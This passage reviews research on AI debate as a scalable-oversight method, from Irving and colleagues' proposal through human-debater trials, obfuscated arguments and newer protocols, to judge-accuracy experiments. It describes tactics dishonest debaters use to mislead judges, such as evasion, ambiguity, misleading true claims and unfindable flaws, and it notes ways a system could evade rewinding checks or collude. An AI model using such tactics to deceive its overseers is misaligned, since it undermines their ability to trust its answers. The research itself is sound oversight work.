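The experiment shows that the evidence a liar selects can hurt the judge less than the evidence an honest opponent selects helps. But the liar could not invent evidence, and the debate was compared only with showing the judge random pixels. An honest adviser with no opponent would presumably have helped the judge at least as much as a debate did, and a dishonest one would have misled it far more often.

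The researchers also tried a game in which two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who could not see it. Each could lie freely but could reveal only one pixel. Suppose the honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green just above or below the spot. The liar then has to invent more details, and the honest player could disprove any of them by revealing a pixel.

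The honest player usually won these informal games, although the researchers limited how fast the judge could ask questions so that the liar had time to think. A pixel can settle a dispute about a spot's colour, but not one about what the spot depicts. If the players agree that a thin line is white but disagree about whether it is a whisker, the judge has to know something about cats.

### How the game differs from a trial

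In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, both debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the implant cases, by contrast, had to argue that silicone causes disease, whatever they believed. The digit experiment assigned one debater a false answer only as a test. If an honest debater beats every possible liar, a debater who is free to choose should choose to be honest.

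A debater can also argue that nobody knows the answer. The judge should reward this only if the debater can justify it, or both debaters would learn to say it about every question. For example, if Alice says that a game is too long to analyse in 100 moves, Bob can challenge her to play it. He wins if he finishes the game within 100 moves, and she wins if she can make it last longer.

In the AI debate game, a debater can win by exposing one flaw, whereas a lawyer or competitive debater is expected to answer all of an opponent's main arguments. Without this rule, a debater could make a hundred claims and win because the opponent had time to refute only ninety. But judges may find the rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weak argument, and Alice refutes the weak one, the judge may still want to believe Bob.

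The rule also works poorly for a case built from many uncertain pieces of evidence, since a witness can be worth hearing even if she is wrong a third of the time. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it.

### Trials with human debaters

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argued that only experiments with people can settle questions about human reasoning and bias. Later that year, a team at OpenAI used people in place of the AI debaters. They reasoned that a physicist paid according to how good her answers look to a layman will give lazy and wrong answers, and that an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would do the same if rewarded that way. A debate format that makes human experts helpful might therefore work for AI systems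 too.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates about short, tricky physics questions. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. They set the target this high because they wanted a format that gave honesty a clear and systematic advantage.

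In their early debates, people simply exchanged free text, and judges could not choose reliably. Online workers hurried through the task, but smart, motivated judges also failed, even though they could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The team then worked mostly among themselves. They looked for a dishonest tactic that succeeded, changed the rules to prevent it, and tried to break the new rules. This was a good way to find weaknesses, but it could not measure how accurate judges would be with new debaters, which later experiments were designed to do.

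Dishonest debaters most commonly used evasion. When an honest debater asked a precise question, the dishonest one would pretend not to understand it, ask a different question in return, and go back to the most appealing part of the argument. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. The team therefore divided the debate into structured rounds. Both debaters present an argument of two to four claims at the same time, and each then lists objections to the other's argument. The debater who receives an objection must concede or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

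Dishonest debaters often did well by breaking the question down in a misleading way and leaving the honest side to attack that breakdown. Requiring both sides to present an argument also helped with this, because the honest debater could always offer a better breakdown.

Structured rounds had a gap that Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call misleading implications. A debater could make several true claims that together suggested a false conclusion, like an expert in the implant trials who describes only the women who fell ill. An opponent who has to dispute one of these claims can't find a false one. The researchers added a meta-debate question to every round, which asks which answer is better given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can choose to dispute that question and explain why the true claims do not support the conclusion.

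When chance decided which debater could choose the next point to examine, some debates went in circles. The dishonest debater could return to the same question at every turn and keep the debate from ever reaching something the judge understood. The team introduced recursion payments, which make a debater give up a small part of her score to choose the next point, so stalling lowers her score every time. If only one debater is willing to give up the points, she chooses. If both are willing, the choice goes to one of them at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

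When debaters gave probabilities, the overconfident one had an advantage. Suppose a certain kind of claim is true 98 per cent of the time. The honest debater says 98 per cent and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the result, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano replaced this with a scoring rule based on the ratio between the probabilities the two debaters gave to the actual result. When the claim is true, the ratio favours the dishonest debater by only 1.02. When the claim is false, it favours the honest debater by 200, because she gave this outcome a 2 per cent chance and her opponent gave it 0.01 per cent. Over 100 cases, with 98 true claims and 2 false ones, the ratios multiply to more than 5,000 to 1 in favour of the honest debater.

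An honest debater may also know that two claims cannot both be true but not know which is false. If she gives each a 50 per cent chance separately, she seems to allow that both might be true. The rules therefore let her state how probable the second claim is if the first is true, which here is zero.

### Cross-examination

Ambiguous language was harder to deal with, because honest debaters also have to use it when they have only 250 characters. A dishonest debater can exploit it by choosing whichever meaning lets her answer the current objection. Suppose she claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, she has counted nothing twice, but the only prime in the second range is 7.

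The same thing happened in a debate about an iceberg that contains air. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does push aside more water, but this does not show that the water level rises. If it means the ice and the air together, pushing aside more water would raise the level, but it does not push aside more. Judges found this hard to follow when the honest debater tried to explain it briefly.

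Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. In a debate between AI systems, the program can save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and it answers without knowing how the debate has gone since. In the iceberg debate, the honest side would ask whether the displacement was that of the ice alone. If the copies agree on one meaning, the honest side attacks the step that fails under that meaning, and if they contradict each other, it shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

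Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers designed substitutes for copying. In one, each debater has a teammate who reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answers questions about it. In another, a debater who hears an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the point where her opponent first used the term.

Cross-examination also extends what debate can do in theory. In a long calculation, the state at the halfway point might fill a billion digits, too many for the judge to read. A dishonest debater can describe that state vaguely and fill in the details later, making them fit the beginning if her opponent disputes the first half of the calculation, or the end if he disputes the second. With cross-examination, he can ask copies of her from earlier in the debate for individual digits. Once their answers fix the halfway state, at least one half of the calculation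 must contain a false step, and he can pursue it.

This raises the class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. For a question in NEXP, the shortest proof of a "yes" may grow exponentially with the length of the question, so a slightly longer question can double the length of the proof. The judge never reads the whole proof, because the debaters lead her to the few places where they disagree. The result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and also that each knows how copies of the other would answer.

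Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but expected that a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat it. They also worried that it could make training unstable. A dishonest debater benefits from giving answers that its opponent cannot predict but its own copies will all repeat. Since the opponent is also a copy, this resembles a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, who must match their teammates' moves but have no private way to agree on one.

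The rules also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so she can accept anything both debaters agree on. Barnes and colleagues argue that this is safe even if both sometimes lie, provided that an honest debater would beat any dishonest one more than half the time. But early in training, both debaters may be less than fully honest. If the judge can recognise only complete honesty, the debaters may get no reward for becoming slightly more honest, and may never learn to tell the truth.

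By the end of 2020, the rules covered all of these tactics but still failed against long arguments whose flaw neither debater could find.

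## What if an argument contains a flaw that nobody can find?

Even when both debaters know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is wrong, the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question their team used, including the iceberg question.

### A number whose factors nobody can find

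Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. Much encryption relies on nobody knowing a fast way to factor such numbers. Suppose two debaters argue about whether this number is prime.

Bob, the honest side, can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor. If an odd number N is prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 15, dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 is not prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. Refined tests of this kind work quickly even on very large numbers. Bob reports the result of such a test and adds a proof that the test is reliable.

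Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she has to rule out every possible factor up to the square root of RSA-2048, which has 309 digits. In a slightly simplified version of the example, she picks a dividing point X and claims that no factor lies below X and that no factor lies between X and the square root. RSA-2048 is not prime, so one of these claims is false. Bob has to guess which one, because if he could always tell, he could keep splitting the range until he found the factor, and he can't factor a number this large.

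Alice then splits whichever range Bob picks. If each dividing point leaves him with an even chance, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being on the right path after ten rounds. After about a thousand rounds, the range has shrunk to a single number. The judge divides RSA-2048 by that number, finds a remainder, and decides for Alice. Bob won the earlier debate about primes up to 64 by following the same kind of path, but there he knew at every turn which half contained the mistake.

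Alice can also make the same complaint about Bob's proof that the test is reliable. His proof has two parts, a lemma and an argument that the lemma is enough, and she says that at least one of them must be wrong, although she cannot tell which. Every step in Bob's proof is right, and almost every step in Alice's is, but the judge meets the same disagreement however far she follows either one. One debater says that a step is right, and the other says that it is very probably right but might not be.

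Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate in practice. Bob could explain that checking the proof is much easier than finding a factor. The judge would then see that failing to find a mistake supports Bob's proof but does little to support Alice's claims. Barnes and Christiano think the arguments in their physics debates were harder to tell apart.

### Building a false case from uncertain claims

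Barnes and Christiano also describe a general method for defending a false conclusion. The debater finds a related claim that would probably be true if the conclusion were true, and that has about an even chance of being true otherwise. She then asserts both the claim and that the conclusion follows from it. For example, an expert might argue that silicone triggers a certain antibody and that the antibody causes the disease. If silicone does not cause the disease, at least one of these claims is false, but a rival expert may not know which one.

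Formal logic shows why the flaw becomes harder to find with every round. Suppose Alice argues for the false conclusion F by asserting the uncertain claim A and "if A, then F". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So her first assertion is false if A is false, and her second is false if A is true.

She then defends "A" with another uncertain claim, B, and defends "if A, then F" with a third, C. This gives her four assertions, and exactly one of them is false:

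| Facts | The false assertion |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false and B is false | If "B implies A", then A |
| A is true and C is true | If C, then "A implies F" |
| A is true and C is false | If "C implies that A implies F", then "A implies F" |

If A, B and C are independent and each has an even chance of being true, each of the four assertions has a one in four chance of being the false one. A third round produces eight assertions, one of them false, and ten rounds produce 1,024. Each of the 1,024 has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, although together they imply something false.

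### Why the judge sees nearly the same thing

Suppose the judge checks 50 of the 1,024 assertions at random and finds nothing wrong. She would always get this result if the argument were sound, and would get it 95 per cent of the time if the argument contained one flaw. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.05, so if she began at even odds, she should now be 51 per cent confident that the argument is sound. She would have to check 973 assertions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there is time for that, the debaters could write out their whole arguments and let a checker read them.

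The judge can't identify the dishonest side by the length of its argument either. Experts often reach conclusions by shortcuts they trust from experience, and in a debate they have to replace these with many small steps that a lay person can follow. One honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 claims when only one branch had reached a point the judge could settle. In such debates the honest side often needed the judge to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single small claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

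One reader of their post suggested that the honest side should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. But an expert may be suspicious only because she has worked on many physics problems and this approach feels messy to her, and she may not be able to support that feeling with an argument a judge could check.

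The evidence for this problem is limited because the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. The team had also worked only on physics, and debates about other material, such as a written text, might go differently.

The earlier proofs that debate can settle questions in PSPACE and NEXP assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, we can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. For questions in this class, one party can write out a proof of manageable length, and a checker with limited time, who may choose some steps at random, will usually judge it correctly. A debate could then establish only what the honest debater could have written out in full. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justifiably confident about many things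 that they could not prove to a lay person in this way.

They saw two cases in which random checking is still enough. The argument may be short enough to search, or it may be robust, meaning its conclusion can be false only if many of its steps are false. Later researchers have used both.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the debaters to write out all their reasoning, and show that the judge then has little to do. They treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The debaters predict what a person would say, and only the judge asks a real person.

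In a debate about a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost a company millions, one debater writes out its reasoning about every passage in steps that a careful reader could check. Its opponent reads all of it and points to a step that a person would reject, and a human rater checks only that step. The rater reads a small, fixed number of sentences no matter how long the contract is.

The main theorem for predictable judgments covers any task that takes T steps of reasoning and S units of memory. The honest side needs time roughly proportional to T × log T, the judge's calculations take time proportional to S × log T, and the number of human judgments stays constant. The honest side wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also extended the result to human judgments that vary by chance. In that case, the honest side wins with a higher probability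 than the dishonest side could, and repeating the debate makes the difference clearer.

If debaters must write out the whole argument, obfuscation fails because the honest side can read every step. An AI system can handle a thousand steps, but Alice could not write out her search for factors of RSA-2048, which would mean listing about 10³⁰⁸ candidates. But debaters can then no longer explore only a small part of an argument too long to write down. An AI system that wrote a large program, for example, would have to document why every piece works and have an answer ready for any plausible criticism.

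### Making the challenger state the odds

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol meant to keep debates short without rewarding obfuscation. They first published it in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is, instead of having to say which is false as in earlier protocols. Alice then has to point to a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

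Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so he gives each sub-claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and her main claim no chance. Alice picks one sub-claim and says that 90 per cent is too low, and a person checks it. If it is true, which happens nine times in ten, she gains 0.1, the amount by which Bob's estimate was too low. If it is false, she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She could do better only by knowing more than Bob about where the flaw is.

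A full debate repeats this over several rounds. Bob gives new probabilities for the parts of the sub-claim Alice picked, and she also earns a reward if she correctly predicts how these will conflict with what he said before. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late wins back more than she lost earlier.

An honest Alice does well against any Bob if she can answer all the sub-claims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable, with stability parameter ρ, if small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. More exactly, whenever the answer to each sub-claim changes with probability at most ε, the following must hold:

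P(the main answer changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose that Alice is honest and supports a true claim with a hundred sub-claims, all true and all necessary. A dishonest Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only one percentage point off on each sub-claim, so Alice gains almost nothing by exposing him. Here ρ is 100. Bob would say the same about an argument that did contain one hidden flaw, and the judge cannot tell the two situations apart. The protocol therefore makes Alice lose in both. It rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones, although an honest Alice can still win if she finds a different argument for the claim that is stable.

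The protection against a dishonest Alice does not depend on stability. For any strategy she adopts, some Bob can keep her average reward down using only moderately more computation than she does. This Bob depends on her strategy, so Alice has to commit to one first, and game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. If training reaches this equilibrium, Alice answers all but a small share of questions correctly. But because the guarantee covers only averages, she may still win with a wrong answer to a particular question.

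The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to build him, because constructing him would require knowing the true answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so the result is useful only if each round has few.

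Even experts can miss a flaw in a long argument about debate. The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, which measure how likely one sub-claim is given the others. The corrected definition uses each sub-claim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the mistake.

### Rejecting arguments that one error can overturn

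The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI system that has done social science research and claims that a statistical assumption is justified. In their example, everyone agrees to accept the claim if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

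Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers, or two thirds, support her. If fewer than half actually do, then at most 49 support her, and at least 17 of her 66 are false examples. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are false, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a false one, which is slightly more than one in four.

Now suppose Alice claims only 50 supporting papers. A single wrong paper would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses at once, even if all 50 papers support her.

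| Papers that Alice says support her, out of 99 | Errors needed to overturn her majority | Lowest chance that one random check finds an error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 52 | 3 | 6% | 17.3 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column gives what mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity. It measures the same thing as the stability parameter ρ, and it applies to any rule for combining sub-claims, not only to majorities. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ, which cannot be negative. Every set of errors that would overturn Alice's conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that satisfies this:

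sensitivity = minimum of (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q)

When Alice claims 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so that any 17 add up to 1. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9.

Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the answers she got wrong form one of the sets that would overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob's chance of picking a sub-claim she got wrong is therefore at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. Alice then has to break down the sub-claim he picked in the same way, and this repeats until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

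If the debate has d levels and the sensitivity never exceeds ρ, Bob's chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, a full search would cover 99³ = 970,299 branches. With a sensitivity limit of 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a false claim. To raise this to 95 per cent, the debaters would have to hold 191 debates, each needing one human judgment. Alice would give about 57,000 answers, 99 at each level of each debate. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human judgments to one, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 branches.

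The guarantee holds for each question, so Alice cannot make up for dishonesty on one by being accurate on others. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob has to adapt to Alice. But Alice still has to be able to solve every sub-problem that might come up, and to find a breakdown whose sensitivity stays within the limit at every level.

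### Why another protocol could not do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such an argument if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. Suppose an honest Bob, who can see the entire argument, helps the judge ask m questions about it. The argument has d levels and a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step. There is always another possible set of human answers that would overturn the conclusion and differs only in places where their chance of looking is at most m/ρ^d. If they miss those places, they see exactly what they would have seen if the conclusion were true.

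In the example of the 50 papers, someone who reads five of them has at most a 10 per cent chance of finding an error if Alice has hidden it in the paper he is least likely to read. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, a checker needs at least 58 questions to be right 95 per cent of the time, whichever set of answers is the real one. The protocol's 191 judgments are therefore at most about 3.3 times the minimum.

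The limit assumes that the final questions are all different, since one answer would otherwise settle many of them. It also assumes that human judgment is a black box. If the debaters had a complete description of how people make judgments, they could use mathematical relations between the answers to check many at once. This is how a single untrusted prover can convince a checker of any true statement in PSPACE. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgment like a computer program, but they leave open whether some weaker knowledge of its structure would help. They also ask whether a protocol could make more use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

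### How much of a debate the judge has to read

A different line of work measures how much of the judge's time a debate takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits, or zeros and ones, that the judge has to read. In a debate about a calculation, Alice writes down every intermediate result, and Bob points to one step that does not follow from the results before it. If the calculation has about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. The paper shows that for essentially every question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

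This result is encouraging for anyone who has to pay human judges, but it does not help with obfuscation, because the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and so Bob can always find the flaw.

### Questioning a single system by rewinding it

All of these protocols need one debater to argue for the right answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies what a judge can learn from a single AI system that may be lying. One of its protocols covers robust calculations, whose results stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments they use change. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes such checks more efficient by saving an AI system's state and returning to it.

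The system first works out what a human would judge wherever the calculation needs a human judgment, and records the calculation. The checker asks about one part of this record, returns the system to its saved state, and asks about another part. As in cross-examination, the system cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. The checker then compares a random sample of the claimed judgments with real ones. If a false result would require more than 10 per cent of the claimed judgments to be wrong, checking 29 of them will find an error in a false result more than 95 per cent of the time.

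Guan and colleagues tested the method with an image-recognition program in place of human judgment. They modelled the program on the judge in the earlier experiment with hidden digits. The largest calculation used about 67 million of the program's answers, and the checker needed to look at only about 76 answers. Checking was faster than repeating the calculation only when the calculation used more than about seven million answers. For the largest calculation, checking took an eighth of the time.

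Rewinding fails if the system can store notes somewhere the checker does not reset, because it could then learn what the checker had already asked. The calculation also has to be laid out in advance, and the checker has to read through its description once. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, by contrast, Alice can work out how to break down each claim as the debate proceeds.

### Whether the debaters would learn to be honest

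A winning honest strategy is useful only if training finds it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know how the judge decides and have to learn it from her verdicts, without ever being told the true answers.

In one example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round, and the first debater can support its answer with one of two arguments. One argument always leads the judge to the truth, but with the other, the judge accepts whatever the second debater says. There is a one in four chance that the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the unreliable argument. If the second debater then agrees, the judge approves, the first debater has no reason to change, and they repeat the mistake forever.

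The second debater's behaviour is consistent with minimising its worst-case losses, although it looks absurd, because it would lose every round anyway against an unanswerable argument. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses it could have avoided, which solves the problem in the example. In another example, opposed debaters can still be wrong in half of all rounds under this rule, while two debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

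Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers study cooperation further. But their cooperating debaters have the goal of finding the right answer, and a developer uses debate partly because she does not know whether her systems share that goal. Irving and colleagues designed debate as a contest to avoid collusion.

The results on mistaken judges may matter more in practice. In ordinary machine learning, where a system sees the correct answer after each attempt, a few wrong labels cause roughly as many extra mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems in which each misjudged round can cause many more. If the debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k misjudged rounds can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, even when the debaters cooperate. These problems were designed to be difficult, so debaters might learn more easily in practice.

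### Stable arguments and reliable judges

Nobody has proved that the questions people care about can be broken down stably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that claims resting on many pieces of uncertain evidence will be stable, and that debaters can use machine-checkable proofs for mathematics, where one wrong step ruins an argument. But many real arguments combine both kinds of reasoning. For example, a majority of 66 out of 99 papers is fairly stable, but each paper may depend on a statistical analysis with 30 steps that must all be right. The second level then has a sensitivity of 30, and Bob's guaranteed chance of reaching an error falls from about one in four to about one in 120.

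The debaters also have to agree on how the sub-claims bear on the main claim. If researchers published only the studies that found a link, most of the published papers could support a false conclusion even though every paper was honest and correct. Random checks of the papers would find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the rule that whatever most papers support is true.

The protocols of Brown-Cohen and Li also treat the final human judgment as the truth. In the three-level example, suppose the judge errs at random on 1 per cent of the claims that reach her. An honest Alice would then have about an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one of 191 debates, so a single loss would no longer show that she had lied. She would lose 1 per cent of debates, while a dishonest Alice might lose only about 2.5 per cent, and telling them apart reliably would take several hundred debates. Even that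 many would not be enough if the judge's mistakes followed a pattern and Alice could steer the debate towards claims that the judge gets wrong.

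## Do judges get more answers right after watching a debate?

Researchers measure how well judges decide by asking them questions that have known answers but that the judges can't already answer. They usually give one debater the right answer to defend and the other a wrong one, then count how often the judge picks the right one. This count needs to be compared with how often judges were right before the debate, which shows how much they already knew. Most researchers also compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer without an opponent.

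Some experiments create an information gap, meaning that the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. In others, the judge can see everything the debaters see but is worse at the task. A person supervising AI systems could face either situation. So far, debate has helped judges more reliably in the experiments with an information gap.

### Arguing about a story the judge has not read

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested short debates on hard reading-comprehension questions. Judges had 90 seconds with the passage and also read arguments for different answers, with at most one round of refutation. The arguments did not make them significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) suggests that these judges may have learned more from skimming the passage than from the debaters. The debaters also knew they would not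 have to defend their claims for long.

Michael and colleagues tested debate with questions about science fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters, which the judges could not see. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, including twelve members of New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so debaters could not invent helpful passages, though they could still leave out damaging ones. Judges could ask questions and chose when to end the debate, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

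Almost all judges began close to 50 per cent, because nobody could guess the plot. They were right after 84 per cent of the 154 debates between people, and after 74 per cent of the 96 consultancies with people. The difference is only just statistically significant, and the true gap could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. When GPT-4, an AI system from OpenAI, argued instead, judges were right after 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies.

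GPT-4 was worse than human consultants at convincing judges of a wrong answer. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, and only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters grow more skilled, but less accurate as consultants do. The averages fit that pattern, but the difference between human and AI debates was small enough to be due to chance.

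Judges also received a score for how confident they were in the right answer:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who says 50 per cent and stops immediately scores −1. Judges of human debates did slightly better than that, averaging −0.89, and judges of human consultancies did worse, averaging −1.24. Overconfidence explains part of the low scores. When judges of human debates were at least 95 per cent sure, they were right only 88 per cent of the time.

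In 46 per cent of the mistakes judges made in debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25 per cent the judge had stopped after a single round. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant (52 per cent).

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Their debates differed from the physics debates in which Barnes and Christiano encountered such arguments. Debaters could quote a text, judges could ask questions, and the researchers were not looking for the hardest cases for debate. A debater who has read a story can often point to the passage that contradicts a false claim. Michael and colleagues think harder questions could still make obfuscated arguments a problem. They also warn that the people defending wrong answers may not have found the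 best dishonest strategies.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) held debates between large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The debates were on the same kind of question, again with the text hidden from the judge. They found that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. Human judges of these debates reached an accuracy of up to 88 per cent, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). More persuasive debaters can help a judge if the text supports the right answer better than the wrong one, because the honest side then has more evidence to use.

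### Claims that people already have opinions about

Judges have no opinions about a story they have never read, but Rahman and colleagues studied people who already had opinions about the topic, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who judged 121 specific claims from a fact-checked collection. Even someone who rightly believes that masks help may misjudge a narrower claim, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI system, played the debaters and the consultant. It could look up and cite reference sources, and judges could question it over three rounds.

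Judges were right 63.2 per cent of the time before the debates and 70.1 per cent afterwards. In consultancies, their accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63 to 56 per cent and raised sceptics' from 59 to 64 per cent. Among the sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

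Rahman and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better than always saying 50 per cent, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is clearly worse. Rahman and colleagues tested claims about climate change only with AI judges, so their evidence about people comes entirely from claims about COVID-19.

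In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI system from Anthropic, defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and chose again.

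One pair of statements was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false statement was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that nobody can ban something that does not work.

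Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among the 92 people who read a debate about the statements they had to judge. Nineteen of them changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. Among the 80 people who took part in consultancies instead, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, as sixteen changed to the right answer and eighteen to the wrong one. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, a larger rise than after debates.

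The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the groups were small. Final accuracy after debate was 57.6 per cent, give or take about ten points, which is not clearly better than guessing. The debate and consultancy groups also differed by ten points before anyone had argued with them. At the end, the debate group was nine points ahead, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 6 points behind to 24 ahead. The experiment gives good evidence that these debates corrected more people than they misled, but weaker evidence that people are more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

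Carro and colleagues also asked another 89 people about a statement on the same general topic as the one they had seen debated. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent on the statement they had judged beforehand. The 95 per cent interval for the 58.4 per cent figure runs from 49 to 67 per cent, which includes the earlier score, so they may have learned nothing that carried over to the new statement.

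| Experiment with human judges | Debaters | What the judges lacked | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | About 50% → 84% | About 50% → 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | The story | About 50% → 78% | About 50% → 80% |
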